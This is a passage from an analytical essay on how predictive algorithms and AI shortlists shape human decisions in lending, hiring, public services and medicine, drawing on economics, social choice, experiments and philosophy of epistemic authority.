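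*Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems* distinguishes, in general terms, between targeting people by risk and targeting them by effect. If Y(0) is a person's outcome without help and Y(1) is the outcome with it, targeting by risk uses the expected value of Y(0), while targeting by effect uses the expected value of Y(1) − Y(0). Wang and colleagues give the example of a student who is likely to drop out because he plans to move to another city. The forecast may be right, but extra support would do little to keep him.

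A forecast can also reflect the help that people already receive. In another example, a hospital model predicted a lower risk of readmission for patients with asthma. The hospital had often sent these patients to intensive care, where better treatment reduced their risk. If doctors had given these patients less care because of their low scores, they would have removed the treatment that made the scores low.

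### The case against predictive optimization

Wang and colleagues use the term "predictive optimization" for systems in which machine learning predicts a person's future outcome and the prediction is used to make a decision about them. They reviewed 387 reports, articles and web pages, found 47 possible examples and examined eight closely. According to Wang and colleagues, one of these, the lender Upstart, claimed to have fully automated about three-quarters of its loans.

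They argue that developers sell these systems as accurate, fair and efficient, and that seven problems undermine the claims:

- Good predictions may not lead to good decisions, as with the rain dance.
- The system may predict a poor stand-in for what people care about, as when developers used health costs to measure need.
- The people in the training data may differ from those the system is used on.
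- No method predicts individual lives very accurately.
- If two groups have different rates of an outcome, a calibrated score can't generally give both groups the same rate of false alarms.
- People need a way to contest decisions, and providing one uses up some of the time saved.
- People change their behaviour to get better scores.

In a hypothetical example, an American state replaces its minimum driving age with a predicted risk of accidents, and several of these problems arise at once. Families move to wealthier neighbourhoods to improve their children's scores. Parents can't plan for when a child will be able to drive, and teenagers who fail can't find out why.

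Wang and colleagues conclude that we should treat such systems as illegitimate unless their developers can justify them. They expect more justification when the stakes are high and people have little choice, so a travel agency that predicts who might want a holiday has less to prove than a court that predicts crime.

One reply is that the alternatives are also flawed. Recht quotes the critique and contrasts it with the work of Ernest Burgess, a sociologist who built a parole score in Illinois in the 1920s. Burgess wanted parole to be more liberal and thought a score could be fairer and less political than the people then making the decisions. Wang and colleagues partly accept this kind of argument. They say a flawed system may be legitimate if no alternative, including shutting it down, would avoid its flaws without causing other serious harm.

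Another reply is based on results. Ludwig, Mullainathan and Rambachan (2024), in *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Algorithms*, estimate the social return on algorithms in regulation, criminal justice, medicine and education, and find large benefits at no net cost to the government in each case. They recommend more research and careful evaluation, and do not claim that use of these systems should necessarily expand. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems* reports mixed results. In a randomised trial at Georgia State University, data-driven advising raised graduation rates by seven percentage points. But a widely used warning system for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, missed 67% of patients with sepsis while producing alerts for 18% of all hospital patients.

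Theoretical work also supports both sides. *All AI Models are Wrong, but Some are Optimal* (2025) derives the conditions under which a predictive model leads to the best decisions over time, which differ from the conditions for accurate prediction. But *The Power and Limits of Predictive Approaches to Observational-Data-Driven Optimization* (2016) finds that purely predictive methods, such as setting prices from a model of demand, often perform well even though they solve the wrong problem.

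The main example in *Prediction Policy Problems* is hip and knee replacement. The surgery is painful and recovery takes months, so it is futile if the patient dies soon afterwards. Kleinberg and colleagues used American insurance records to predict which patients would die between one and 12 months after surgery. They then simulated giving the operations of the 10% with the highest predicted risk to other eligible patients. This would have avoided 10,512 futile operations but postponed surgery for 38,533 people who would have survived.

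Wang and colleagues object that the forecast predicts death, not how much each patient would benefit from surgery. Kleinberg and colleagues partly anticipated this, reporting that signs of need, such as visits to a doctor for joint pain, did not vary much with predicted risk. That is some evidence that the riskiest patients didn't stand to gain more from surgery. But it doesn't answer a further objection, that patients value the operation differently and a single cut-off overrides those who would accept a high risk of dying before they could enjoy it. Wang and colleagues concede that their case is weaker if the forecast is used only to reallocate the operations of the riskiest 1%.

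The critics are right that accuracy alone doesn't show that a system does any good. The case for presuming every such system illegitimate is weaker, because trials can test whether a system helps, and some systems have passed. The two sides also agree more than their papers' titles suggest. *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions*, by Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues, says machine learning is valuable only if its users are clear about how predictions relate to decisions and payoffs. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems*, whose many authors include Recht and all four critics, accepts that an institution can have good reasons to help the people at highest risk first, provided it makes those reasons explicit.

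### Formal and real authority

Many institutions let staff override the software, but an officer with that power may still approve almost everything it recommends. Aghion and Tirole (1997), in *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations*, explain why this can be rational. They call the right to decide "formal authority" and effective control over decisions "real authority".

"Formal and Real Authority in Organizations" models a superior and a subordinate who have to choose one of several projects, or none. Some projects would be very bad for both of them, and neither knows at first which ones, but both can spend effort finding out. If the superior learns what the projects are worth, she picks her favourite. If she doesn't, choosing at random would be dangerous, so she approves the subordinate's proposal, as long as their interests are close enough that doing so benefits her on average. He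 then has real authority over the choice, even though she keeps formal authority.

The model also shows how much she gains by informing herself. Let B be the value to her of her favourite project, α the fraction of B that she can expect from his favourite, and e the probability that he is informed. Then being informed is worth

(1 − α × e) × B

to her, before counting the effort. If α and e are both 0.5, this is 75% of B. If α is 0.9 and e is 0.95, it is only 14.5% of B. The better and more trustworthy the adviser, the less reason she has to check his work. Too many tasks and too little time have the same effect. Aghion and Tirole observe that company directors who get involved only when they receive the annual report usually have to approve it.

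Scoring software is an imperfect match for the subordinate because it has no interests and makes no effort. The people who built it and set the cut-off are a closer match. But the officer's position is much like the superior's. She has less information than the system uses about how thousands of similar borrowers behaved, so she can often sensibly approve its recommendation.

Suppose she does this for a year without ever refusing a recommendation. Arguably, she still decided. She could have rejected any recommendation, and her right to do so may have affected what reached her. In an example from Aghion and Tirole, one of the possible projects would cost the superior money. Even if the superior can't tell which one it is, she can refuse to approve any proposal until the subordinate proves that it is not that project. Similarly, if applicants know that the officer rejects applications without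 proof of income, they will include it, and she may never have to reject one.

But if she would have approved every recommendation whatever the file contained, her right to reject them made no difference. An officer who never opens the files can't know when to use that right. It seems better to count an unused right as part of deciding only if some realistic change to a file would have led her to use it, and a year of approvals doesn't show whether one would have.

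### Changing the score, then the file

A more direct test of who decides is to change the score and the file separately. If the officer refused an application at 14%, a researcher could change the score to 6% without changing the file, and see whether she still refuses. The researcher could then restore the 14% and change the file, perhaps by adding a signed contract that will double the applicant's income.

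| | Decision changes with the file | Decision does not change with the file |
|---|---|---|
| **Decision changes with the score** | She weighs the forecast with other reasons | The score settles the outcome |
| **Decision does not change with the score** | She decides without relying on the forecast | Something else settles it, such as an order to refuse everyone |

Responding to the score is reasonable, since a fall from 14% to 6% is a good reason to lend. The worrying result is that nothing in the file can change her mind. A similar test of the finance department's influence is to move the cut-off from 10% to 15% and see whether she now approves applicants at 14%.

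For the test to work, the new document has to contain information that the score doesn't already reflect, and that information has to matter enough to change a reasonable person's decision. If the predicted risk is 60%, perhaps no contract should change the decision. Testing one file proves little, because people are inconsistent and an officer who sees the same application twice may remember it. Using many files, or giving different versions to similar officers, works better. The test shows who controls the outcome but doesn't measure how well they decide. An officer who refused applicants because of their surnames would still be responding to the file. An organisation could also use the test as an audit.

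### What an override rate can show

Overrides, the human decisions that depart from what the system indicated, are much easier to count. Suppose software recommends approving 70 of 100 applications and refusing the other 30. Three officers separately review all 100, and each overrides four recommendations.

Mara reads every file, disagrees with the software about four, and overrides it on those. Ines also reads every file and disagrees about 20, but she has to write a justification for each override, so she overrides only the four she is surest about. Tom reads none of the files. He has heard that managers are suspicious of officers who never override, so he overrides four at random.

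All three have an override rate of 4%. The bank now tests them on 40 more files in which the right decision is clear. In 20, it reverses the score and the recommendation but leaves the file alone. In the other 20, it leaves the score and recommendation alone but adds a document that should reverse the decision. The results might look like this:

| Officer | Overrides in the first 100 files | Followed the reversed recommendation (out of 20) | Changed the decision because of the document (out of 20) |
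|---|---|---|---|
| Mara | 4 | 3 | 18 |
| Ines | 4 | 16 | 4 |
| Tom | 4 | 19 | 0 |

For someone who reads the files, the override rate is the share of cases in which she disagrees with the software, multiplied by the share of those disagreements that she acts on. Mara disagrees in 4% of cases and always acts, while Ines disagrees in 20% and acts on a fifth of those, so both override 4% of cases. The rate doesn't distinguish them from each other or from Tom, who has no opinion to act on. A higher rate wouldn't prove that Tom was paying attention, because he could pick 40 files to override at random. If the software improved, Mara would override it less often while reading just as carefully.

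Ines is the hardest of the three to classify. She has the right to decide and forms a judgment, but in 16 of the first 100 cases she signed a decision that she thought was wrong. The software's recommendation determined those outcomes, partly because the bank demanded written justifications, though she might say that she chose to comply.

The bank could also follow Meehl's advice and check whether the overrides turned out well, but that takes many cases. Suppose Mara lends to four people the software would have refused, each with a true default risk of 14%. The chance that all four repay is about 55%, so four good loans would be weak evidence of good judgment. When she refuses someone the software would have approved, there is no loan to check.

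## When AI draws up the shortlist

Mara, Ines and Tom each had all 100 files, so any of them could have overridden the software on any application. Someone who never sees a rejected application can't override the rejection. Suppose 1,000 people apply for a job and a screening system passes 20 of them to a hiring manager, who reads those 20 applications carefully and hires one person. She chose who got the job, but the system rejected the other 980 applicants without any human reading their applications.

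One way to compare the two contributions is to count them in bits, where each bit halves the number of options. Narrowing N options to n takes log₂(N/n) bits. The system therefore contributed log₂(1,000/20), or about 5.6 bits, and the manager contributed log₂(20), or about 4.3. The table also includes a longer and a shorter shortlist.

| Shortlist | Bits from the system | Bits from the manager | Share of refusals with no human reader |
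|---|---|---|---|
| 500 of 1,000 | 1.0 | 9.0 | 50% |
| 20 of 1,000 | 5.6 | 4.3 | 98% |
| 2 of 1,000 | 9.0 | 1.0 | 99.9% |

A system that drops half the applicants contributes only one of the ten bits, yet half of the rejected applications never reached a human reader. The bits roughly indicate how much choice the manager had left, but an applicant will probably care more about the last column.

The measure also treats every applicant as equally likely to be hired. A lottery that kept 20 names at random would score 5.6 bits, and so would a filter that removed 980 people who lacked a licence the job requires. The manager would never have hired those 980, so the filter hardly limited her. To account for this, let P be the probability that she would have picked one of the 20 after reading all 1,000 applications. The shortlist then contributes log₂(1/P) bits. If everyone is equally likely to be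 hired, P is 2% and the contribution is still 5.6 bits. If P is 90%, it is 0.15 bits. If P is 0.1%, because the system removed almost everyone she would have wanted, it is 10 bits. In practice, employers rarely know P because nobody reads the other 980 applications.

Neither version shows who chose the criteria. If the manager herself asked for the licence, some of the system's 5.6 bits are really hers.

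### When a shortlist changes nothing

A shortlist doesn't change whom the manager picks if it includes the person she would have picked from the full set and if leaving out some candidates doesn't change her mind about that person.

The economist Amartya Sen named the second condition property alpha. It requires that if someone would choose an option from a set, they would also choose it from any smaller part of that set that still includes it. For example, if the best chess player in the world is Norwegian, that player must also be the best in Norway. Anyone who ranks all the options from best to worst and takes the best one available satisfies property alpha.

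The first condition is hard to meet exactly, but the manager loses little if the system drops her favourite and keeps someone she would have liked almost as well. The system's value also depends on what she would have done without it. A manager who has time for only 20 files and picks them at random has a 2% chance of including her favourite. A filter that kept her favourite 60% of the time would be a great improvement, even though it would fail the condition in the other 40% of searches.

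The second condition fails more often than one might expect. Suppose the manager is comparing these candidates:

| Candidate | Years of experience | Test score |
|---|---|---|
| Leila | 9 | 70 |
| Owen | 5 | 90 |
| Piotr | 4 | 85 |

Piotr is worse than Owen on both counts, so there is no reason to hire him. But he isn't worse than Leila on both, and his presence can make Owen look like the obvious choice. A manager who would choose Leila over Owen might choose Owen when Piotr is also on the list. That violates property alpha, because removing Piotr, whom she would never have hired, changes who gets the job.

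Marketing researchers have reported this "decoy effect" since the early 1980s. Later attempts to reproduce it often failed when people saw pictures or verbal descriptions instead of figures. It has appeared most reliably when options are presented with figures, as they are in a shortlist with scores beside each name.

Other violations are sensible. A manager might avoid both the cheapest and the most expensive candidate because she thinks the first is probably weak and the second will soon leave. If the system removes the most expensive candidate, she avoids the next most expensive one instead.

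Decoys also make it harder to say what a harmless shortlist would be. If the manager would choose Owen with Piotr on the list and Leila without him, her choice from the full set wouldn't settle which of these is really hers, because the full set has decoys too. But whoever decides whether Piotr appears has some influence over her choice between Owen and Leila.

### Who controls the menu

Someone with consistent preferences can still end up with a result that another person picked. The standard model of this comes from Romer and Rosenthal's *Political Resource Allocation, Controlled Agendas, and the Status Quo* (1978), which was written with local referendums on public spending in mind. An agenda setter, such as a school board, proposes a budget. If voters reject it, a fallback budget takes effect, determined by a rule the setter can't change. The setter wants to spend as much as possible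 and knows what the voters will accept.

For example, suppose a single voter's ideal budget is 50, and she minds overspending and underspending equally. If the fallback is 20, rejecting the proposal leaves her 30 away from her ideal. She prefers anything closer, so the setter proposes a budget just under 80, and she votes for it.

Nobody deceived or pressed her, and she voted for the option she preferred. Yet she is hardly better off than with the fallback, and the setter got almost four times as much money. She would also do well in the test of changing the score and the file separately, because she pays attention to what she is shown and would have voted against 85. That test measures how someone responds to the options she receives, so it can't detect whether somebody else chose those options to produce a particular response.

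If the voter's ideal is m and the fallback q is below it, the setter can get up to 2m − q. With an ideal of 50, a fallback of 40 limits the setter to 60, while a fallback of zero allows 100. If the fallback is 50 or above, the voter will reject any increase. The setter's power therefore depends on how bad the fallback is for the voter. Romer and Rosenthal give the example of a highway department that wants to replace a bridge. The worse the old bridge is, the more voters will approve for the new one, even though the best size for a new bridge, by the usual cost-benefit reasoning, doesn't depend on the old one's condition.

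They conclude that voters can be better off if the setter may raise some tax without a vote, a result they call seemingly perverse. In the example, a board that could spend 40 without a vote would get at most 60 with one, whereas a board that needed approval for all its spending could get 100.

A later change to Oregon's school budget votes was close to a test of the setter's power. Before 1987, the fallback if voters rejected a budget was often zero or very low. From 1987 to 1990, it was at least the previous year's spending. Corcoran, Romer and Rosenthal, in *The twilight of the setter?*, find that the change sharply limited the setter's ability to win approval for large budgets by threatening voters with the fallback.

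The hiring manager is in a similar position if her only alternative to the shortlist is to leave the job unfilled. Suppose the software that draws up the list comes from a recruitment company that earns a percentage of the new employee's salary. The company would earn the most by showing her the most expensive person she would still prefer to a vacancy. That person can be more expensive if she is more desperate to fill the job. A longer list may not protect her. The voter, with 20 as the fallback, would still end up with 79 if she could choose among 79, 85, 90 and 95. The manager would gain more from a better fallback, such as the right to see the next 20 applicants or reopen the search.

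*The Setter Model* (Rosenthal, 2012) acknowledges that the model puts "enormous, restrictive structure" on politics. Two of the model's assumptions may not hold for screening software. It assumes that the setter, here whoever built or configured the software, wants something different from the manager, but many employers and suppliers just want her to find a good candidate. It also assumes that the setter knows how far the manager can be pushed, which a supplier may know only roughly.

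But relaxing the assumptions doesn't always weaken the setter. Lupia (1992) examines voters who are unsure what they are voting on. Under certain conditions, a setter with sole control of the agenda can then propose its own favourite policy, which may be far from what any voter wants. Intuitively, the setter has no reason to stop at 79 if voters can't tell 79 from 95. A manager who sees only a summary and a score for each candidate has much the same problem as those voters.

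Letting the setter make several proposals in turn can help the setter rather than the voters, according to a model of legislatures in *Who Controls the Agenda Controls the Polity* (Ali, Bernheim and colleagues, 2022). The setter can tailor each proposal to whatever the earlier votes have put in place, and it always gets its favourite outcome, even though the legislators look ahead. The result requires a condition on preferences that holds in many settings with a wide range of possible policies, such as dividing up a sum of money. It is more of a worry for hiring panels than for a lone manager, because different majorities on a panel can approve different steps. A manager with consistent preferences who can always keep what she has will never agree to a series of steps that leaves her worse off.

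### An experiment in which narrowing helped

In the examples so far, the person narrowing the options has had different aims from the person choosing. When they share a goal, narrowing can produce better results than either would get alone. *Narrowing Action Choices with AI Improves Human Sequential Decisions* (Straitouri, Tsirtsis and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that reduces a person's options at each step of a task and requires the person to choose from those that remain.

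People who receive a recommendation have to judge when to trust it, and they often judge badly. The system avoids this problem by removing the actions that an AI rates poorly. The AI scores every action, and the system rescales the scores so that the best action gets 1 and the worst gets 0, then keeps every action whose score is within a margin ε of the best. Suppose five actions have rescaled scores of 1, 0.95, 0.88, 0.6 and 0. The person can choose between the first two if ε is 0.1, and among the first three if ε is 0.15.

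The margin therefore controls how much freedom the person has. At ε = 1 every action is available, and at ε = 0 only the action the AI scores highest is, apart from the effect of a small random boost that the system adds to the score of every other action. Because of this boost, a small change in ε only slightly changes how often each set of actions appears, so people's average results also change smoothly. This makes it easier to find the best margin by trial. The search method tests the middle of each range of ε, discards ranges that do clearly worse than the best one, and splits the rest in half to test again.

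The best margin does at least as well on average as either extreme, because a designer could always choose that extreme. If the AI alone is better than the person alone, for example, the designer can set ε to zero. The experiment tested whether some margin in between beats both extremes, which the theory doesn't guarantee.

Straitouri and colleagues recruited 1,600 people online to play ten rounds each of a game about fighting a wildfire. The forest was a grid of 100 tiles. At each step the player put out the fire on one burning tile, while the other burning tiles could spread it to their healthy neighbours. Fire spread more easily to tiles with more trees, and a tile burned for three steps unless the player put it out. The player's score was the number of healthy tiles left at the end. The AI was a neural network trained on 150,000 simulated rounds. Players saw all the burning tiles but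 could not select the ones the system had ruled out, which were faded.

With the best margin, around 0.1, players did 29.65% better than players who could choose any burning tile. They also did 2.31% better than the AI playing alone, although the AI was far better than unaided players. The percentages compare total scores, in which each tile that catches fire counts as minus one and later losses count slightly less. A 30% gain therefore seems to mean about 30% fewer tiles lost, rather than 30% more forest saved.

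The comparison with the AI is more interesting for the narrowing view, because players choosing among the AI's top options improved on its first choice. This suggests that human choice can help even when a machine is much better than people at a task. Straitouri and colleagues point out that people often know things a system can't easily take in, such as what a patient has told a doctor. But in this game the AI and the players both had the state of the forest to work from, so the players probably helped by correcting the AI's mistakes among actions it rated almost equally.

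The lead over the AI is statistically significant (p = 0.01) but small, and choosing the best of many margins using the same games that measure the gain tends to overstate it. Straitouri and colleagues also acknowledge that they tested only one toy game and that their findings might not apply to real tasks. They kept the margin fixed throughout each round, and a system that varied how much freedom people had by situation might do better.

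A larger concern is that the game's score counts all tiles equally, and both the AI and the search for the best margin aimed to save as many as possible. A real fire officer might want to protect a village, or the only nesting site of a rare bird, even if more forest burned elsewhere. If the tile she needed to reach had a low score, the system would have ruled it out. If the system had only recommended a different tile, she could have ignored the recommendation. In that respect, this kind of narrowing limits her more than advice does, although people who defend the narrowing view tend to treat a reduced set of options as the milder form of influence.

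The experiment shows that people can help pursue a goal the designers set, but it can't show that they would keep any say over the goal. Choosing ε for the best score also doesn't protect the freedom that players had. If the AI improved until people no longer corrected any of its mistakes, this method would set ε to zero and leave them no choice.

### How little choice feels like enough

People may want a real choice even when having one doesn't improve the result. In *Give Me a Choice*, Faas, Bergs and colleagues (2024) tested how restricting options affects the people choosing. Their 274 participants watched ten videos of delivery drones running into trouble, such as a failing battery or strong wind. After each video, they had up to seven seconds to pick an action to save the drone. The screen always showed six actions, including flying higher and landing immediately. Depending on the group,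 participants could pick any of the six, or a simulated AI had greyed out all but four, two or one.

In the first nine rounds, exactly one action would save the drone, and it was always among the options shown. Participants with a single option therefore made the best decisions, as long as they clicked in time. They were also faster, and they found the task less demanding than those with four or six options did. But they felt less autonomous than every other group, and they rated the work as less meaningful than those with two or six options did. Both differences grew over the rounds, even though participants used the system for only about ten minutes.

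Going from six options to two made much less difference, even though the AI had then done most of the narrowing (1.6 of 2.6 bits). Post-hoc comparisons showed no significant difference in perceived autonomy or accuracy between the groups with two, four and six options. Accuracy may have stayed similar because Faas and colleagues filled the shorter lists with the actions that people in an earlier study had chosen most often, so a participant with two options chose between the right answer and a popular wrong one. Straitouri and colleagues' system instead kept the actions that an AI rated close to the best.

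Among participants with at least two options, each extra point of felt autonomy on the seven-point scale was associated with a share of correct decisions about five percentage points higher. People who keep saving the drone may feel more in control because of it, so this doesn't show that feeling autonomous improves decisions.

Faas and colleagues see a possible benefit, because a system could rule out dangerous actions without making people feel useless. But they also note that if two options are enough to make people feel they are deciding, a designer could abuse this by offering "pseudo-choices" that make little practical difference. A manager's belief that she made the decision is therefore weak evidence that the shortlist gave her a meaningful choice.

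The experiment has obvious limits. The participants were not drone pilots, nothing real was at stake, and the AI never greyed out the right answer until the last round, when none of the six actions would have worked. An AI that sometimes removed the right option would have made the groups with fewer choices less accurate, and perhaps more resentful. Faas and colleagues also describe an earlier case study of loan officers whose main job was to enter information into an AI system and tell applicants what it had decided. The officers began to manipulate the information to influence the outcome.

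### The 980 applicants nobody read about

The manager's freedom to choose among 20 people doesn't help the other 980. In *Is That Your Final Decision?*, Binns and Veale (2021) examine processes in which only some stages are automated. They start from Article 22 of the GDPR, the European Union's data protection law, which restricts significant decisions made solely by automated means. They identify five complications, all of which the hiring example illustrates.

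Human involvement can be adequate overall and still miss some people entirely. If an AI system screens out 980 of 1,000 applicants and a manager carefully reads the remaining 20 files, the employer can truthfully say that she reads every file she receives. The process is partly human for those 20 applicants, but it is wholly automated for the other 980 because nobody reads their files.

It is also unclear what counts as the decision. If there was one decision, about whom to hire, the manager made it. But one could equally say that the system made 1,000 decisions, each about whether an applicant should go forward, and that the manager then made 20 more. People who think AI only narrows the options usually have the single hiring decision in mind, while a rejected applicant has reason to think about the decision the system made about her.

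It is also unclear whether a stage counts as significant because of what it could do to an applicant or only because of what it did. Screening could have ended any applicant's chances, but it did not end those of the 20 who passed. For the weakest of the 980 it rejected, it may have made no difference to the result, because the manager would have rejected them too.

The last two complications concern the influence of early stages on later ones. An automated stage can rule out an outcome before any human is involved, however thorough the human review that follows. A court or regulator that looks only at the final step may also overlook stages that mattered more. Binns and Veale conclude that these problems will make it hard for courts and regulators to find clear, fair and consistent interpretations in many realistic cases.

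In a review of their article for Jotwell, an online journal that recommends legal scholarship, Mireille Hildebrandt considers the last complication perhaps the most significant. She describes it as the effect of earlier automated decisions on the final decision-maker's "choice architecture", meaning the way the options reach that person. In one of her examples, software estimates how much someone would be willing to pay and passes the estimate to a human who decides about insurance or housing. She adds that such sorting is made more powerful by automation bias, people's tendency to accept an automated output without checking it properly.

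An early stage can have this influence without refusing anyone. Suppose a system sorts visa applications into one pile that officials check quickly and another that they examine closely. Officials decide every case, but they are more likely to find flaws in the second pile, even if flaws are equally common in both. Binns (2019) uses the heading "Unequal application of discretion" in *Explaining algorithms and automation*, a set of slides that cites an official inspection of British visa processing. In another heading, Binns warns that automation upstream may "fetter", or restrict, officials' discretion downstream.

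The 980 refusals were not human decisions because, as with the bank's 10% cut-off, people chose a policy and nobody considered the individual cases. Employers have always rejected some people without reading their applications properly. A manager with 1,000 paper forms might have stopped at the first 50, or thrown out everyone without a degree, and a consistent filter may well be fairer than that. It would therefore be wrong to compare the system with a careful human reading of all 1,000 files, which was probably never on offer.

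Whether the filter is fairer depends on whom it removes. The shortlist includes only the applicants it kept, so someone has to read at least a sample of the rejected applications to find out.

People seem to care more about whether AI makes the final choice than about how many applicants it turns down. Participants in Revealing Reality's (2025) research on recruitment had mixed views about automation, and some saw benefits in a light automated filter at an early stage. They had significant concerns about automated assessments and final decisions, and all of them reacted strongly against a fully automated process. They tended to assume that humans make better decisions because humans can use common sense and read between the lines. Being more tolerant of early filters is reasonable if the filter only checks for a required licence. But a filter that ranks people by predicted performance requires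 much the same judgment as the final choice, and in the hiring example it turns down 980 people while the manager turns down 19.

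## How a ready-made forecast can stand in for deliberation

Unlike a shortlist, a forecast doesn't remove any options, but people who have one may spend less time thinking about what to do. Deliberation has uses besides reaching the right answer, so people can lose something by skipping it even when a machine is more reliable. A forecast affects these other uses in different ways.

### What deliberation does besides reaching an answer

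Suppose a council is deciding whether to close a village school. An AI system forecasts an 80% chance that if the school stays open, it will have fewer than 40 pupils in five years, which would make it expensive to run.

Talking it over could give the councillors options they didn't start with. One might suggest sharing a head teacher with the next village, and another renting the empty classrooms to a nursery. The forecast doesn't include these ideas or rule them out. It might prompt them by showing early on that the school has a problem, and the councillors could then ask for a new forecast for each idea. But if they think their task is to react to the 80%, they will probably consider only keeping the school or closing it.

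Councillors may also change their minds about what matters. One who was thinking mainly about the cost per pupil might hear that closing the school would put six-year-olds on a bus for 80 minutes a day, and decide that this matters more. She can still reconsider after seeing a forecast of pupil numbers, but if the meeting starts with those numbers, the councillors may never discuss the bus journey.

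Forecasts are most helpful for exposing disagreement. *Forecasting tournaments* (2014) notes that "might happen" can mean a probability as low as 10% or as high as 90%, depending on the context. Two councillors who both say that pupil numbers "might recover" could therefore be far apart without knowing it. If one puts the chance at 10% and the other at 70%, they can see that they disagree about the facts and look at birth records together. If both say 20% and still disagree about closing the school, they disagree about how much keeping it open is worth. An official figure makes a disagreement about values easier to see, but it can hide a disagreement about the facts if councillors adopt the official 80% instead of making their own estimates.

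Parents will also want to know why the school closed. Councillors who have debated the closure can explain why they thought the savings justified the bus journeys and why they rejected the shared head teacher. If they only read the forecast, they can explain only why they expected so few pupils. They may be unable to explain even that if nobody on the council knows how the system arrived at 80%.

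### Weighing a forecast or deferring to it

People ordinarily handle conflicting reasons by weighing them and doing whatever has the most support overall, as Perry explains in *Second-Order Reasons*. Someone who treats a forecast as evidence weighs it along with whatever else she knows. She could instead let the forecast pre-empt her own weighing, adopting it and setting her other evidence aside.

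Pre-emption is a concept from legal philosophy. In *The Problem of Authority*, Joseph Raz asks what could justify subjecting one person's will to another's. His main answer, which *Can Raz's Pre-Emption Thesis Survive under a Dworkinian Theory of Law* (2021) sets out, is that an authority is normally legitimate if people would better follow the reasons that already apply to them by accepting its directives as binding than by trying to follow those reasons directly. According to his pre-emption thesis, a legitimate directive replaces a person's own assessment of the case. The directive should already reflect the reasons on both sides, so someone who weighed it against those reasons would count them twice.

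Linda Zagzebski extended this from action to belief. As Lackey (2018) explains in *Experts and Peer Disagreement*, Zagzebski thinks we should adopt the view of someone we recognise as an authority, without weighing it against our own evidence. We can still remember that evidence, just as a driver who stops at a red light still knows she is in a hurry but doesn't weigh her hurry against the law. Zagzebski considers such deference justified if we conscientiously judge that it is more likely to lead us to the truth than working it out ourselves.

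This can also apply to software. Jäger's *Epistemic Authority* (2022) notes that we also speak of instruments as having authority, though he thinks the authority of persons is arguably more fundamental. According to McMyler's *Epistemic Authority, Preemption, and Normative Power*, Zagzebski starts with cases in which I trust the way someone else forms her beliefs more than the way I would form my own. A doctor can trust a program's method in much the same way, whether or not the program has beliefs.

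Suppose the doctor keeps patients in hospital if their risk of getting seriously worse within a week is above 10%. A program puts one patient's risk at 6%. She notices that he is confused, and his daughter says he was fine yesterday. Suppose also that sudden confusion is four times as common in patients who get worse as in those who don't.

If the doctor treats the forecast as evidence, she can combine it with what she has noticed. A risk of 6% means odds of 6 to 94. Multiplying those odds by four to account for what she noticed gives 24 to 94, which is a risk of 24/118, or about 20%, so she keeps him in. If she lets the forecast replace her own judgment, the risk stays at 6% and she sends him home.

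To decide whether to defer, the doctor needs to know whether the program's data reflect the confusion. If they don't, her 20% is the better estimate, and deferring would throw away important information. If a nurse had already recorded the confusion and the program used it, the 6% takes it into account, and multiplying by four would count it twice, which is the mistake Raz warns against.

### The track-record argument

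The main argument for pre-emption is about accuracy. Raz, in a passage that Lackey quotes, imagines someone who makes up her own mind first and then gives extra weight to the authority's verdict. She makes mistakes as rarely as the authority when she ends up agreeing with it, but as often as before when she still disagrees. If she has no other relevant information, as Raz assumes, she can match the authority's record only by deferring every time.

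Suppose the doctor and the program each predict whether 1,000 patients will get worse. The program predicts 900 cases correctly and the doctor 700, and their mistakes are unrelated. They would disagree on 340 patients, and the program would be right on 270 of those and the doctor on 70.

| What the doctor does when they disagree | Correct predictions out of 1,000 |
|---|---|
| Always follows her own view | 700 |
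| Follows her own view in half the cases, chosen at random | 800 |
| Always follows the program | 900 |
| Follows her own view in 40 cases and is right in 30 | 920 |

The first three rows support Raz's argument. In the last row she does better than the program because she has some idea of when her own judgment is more accurate, perhaps from having seen a patient that day. The argument therefore supports complete deference only for people who can't tell when to depart from the forecast. The table shows that this needn't be everyone, though it may be most people, since Meehl's successors found that clinicians rarely beat formulas.

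Zagzebski also cites experiments in which a light flashes green 75% of the time and red otherwise. Rats learn to choose green every time and are right 75% of the time. People tend to guess green only 75% of the time, which makes them right in about 62.5% of cases (0.75 × 0.75 + 0.25 × 0.25). But these people weighed their evidence badly, since someone who weighed it well would also choose green every time. The experiments give us a reason to defer if we expect to weigh evidence badly, but they don't show that deferring works better than weighing it well.

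### Objections to pre-emption

One of Lackey's two objections in the 2018 chapter is that pre-emption can make extremists' beliefs rational. Someone raised among white supremacists might conscientiously judge that she will do best by believing what her community believes, because the community has shaped how she judges.

Lackey's other objection is that people who defer completely have no grounds for rejecting an absurd claim. Suppose someone regards her pastor as an authority on morality, and he says that women are morally inferior to men. If his word replaces all her evidence about women, it is rational for her to believe him. Similarly, if the program returned a 6% risk for a patient who had stopped breathing, a doctor who had set her own evidence aside would have no reason to doubt it.

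Jäger describes a standard reply, which is that a patient should stop treating a doctor as an authority if her advice used to be sensible but she now tells him to take 4,000 pills a day. Thomas Grundmann adds that laypeople can find grounds for this outside the field, for example if other authorities disagree or the doctor contradicts herself. This works for the pills but less well for the patient who has stopped breathing, because the evidence that the program has failed is medical, and the doctor using the program was supposed to set medical evidence aside.

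Lackey later added, in *Preemption and the Problem of the Predatory Expert*, that an expert who wants to exploit people benefits if those people disregard their own evidence that something is wrong. The philosopher Augusto Kern Hexsel defends a narrower version of pre-emption, in which we may rationally disagree with an authority only in a limited range of cases. He argues that this version doesn't leave people vulnerable to predatory experts.

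Another difficulty arises when the authority and the person already agree, as Jäger argued in *Epistemic Authority, Preemptive Reasons, and Understanding* (2015). Suppose the doctor has examined a patient and concluded for good reasons that he is at low risk, and the program then puts his risk at 6%. If she replaced her reasons with the program's figure, she would understand his condition less well and have less to tell his family if they asked.

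*Epistemic Authority, Epistemic Preemption, and the Intellectual Virtues* (2016) argues that political authority and authority over belief are too different for Raz's argument to carry over. One difference is that part of the law's value comes from everyone following it. A driver who decided for herself at each traffic light whether to stop would be dangerous even if her judgment were good. A doctor's private opinion about a patient's risk doesn't endanger anyone in that way.

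Lackey instead treats experts as advisers whose opinions are evidence, possibly very strong evidence. For forecasts, this may differ little in practice from a modest version of pre-emption. On either view, the doctor should accept the program's figure unless she has a specific reason to depart from it, such as a symptom missing from its data.

### When the machine's track record misleads

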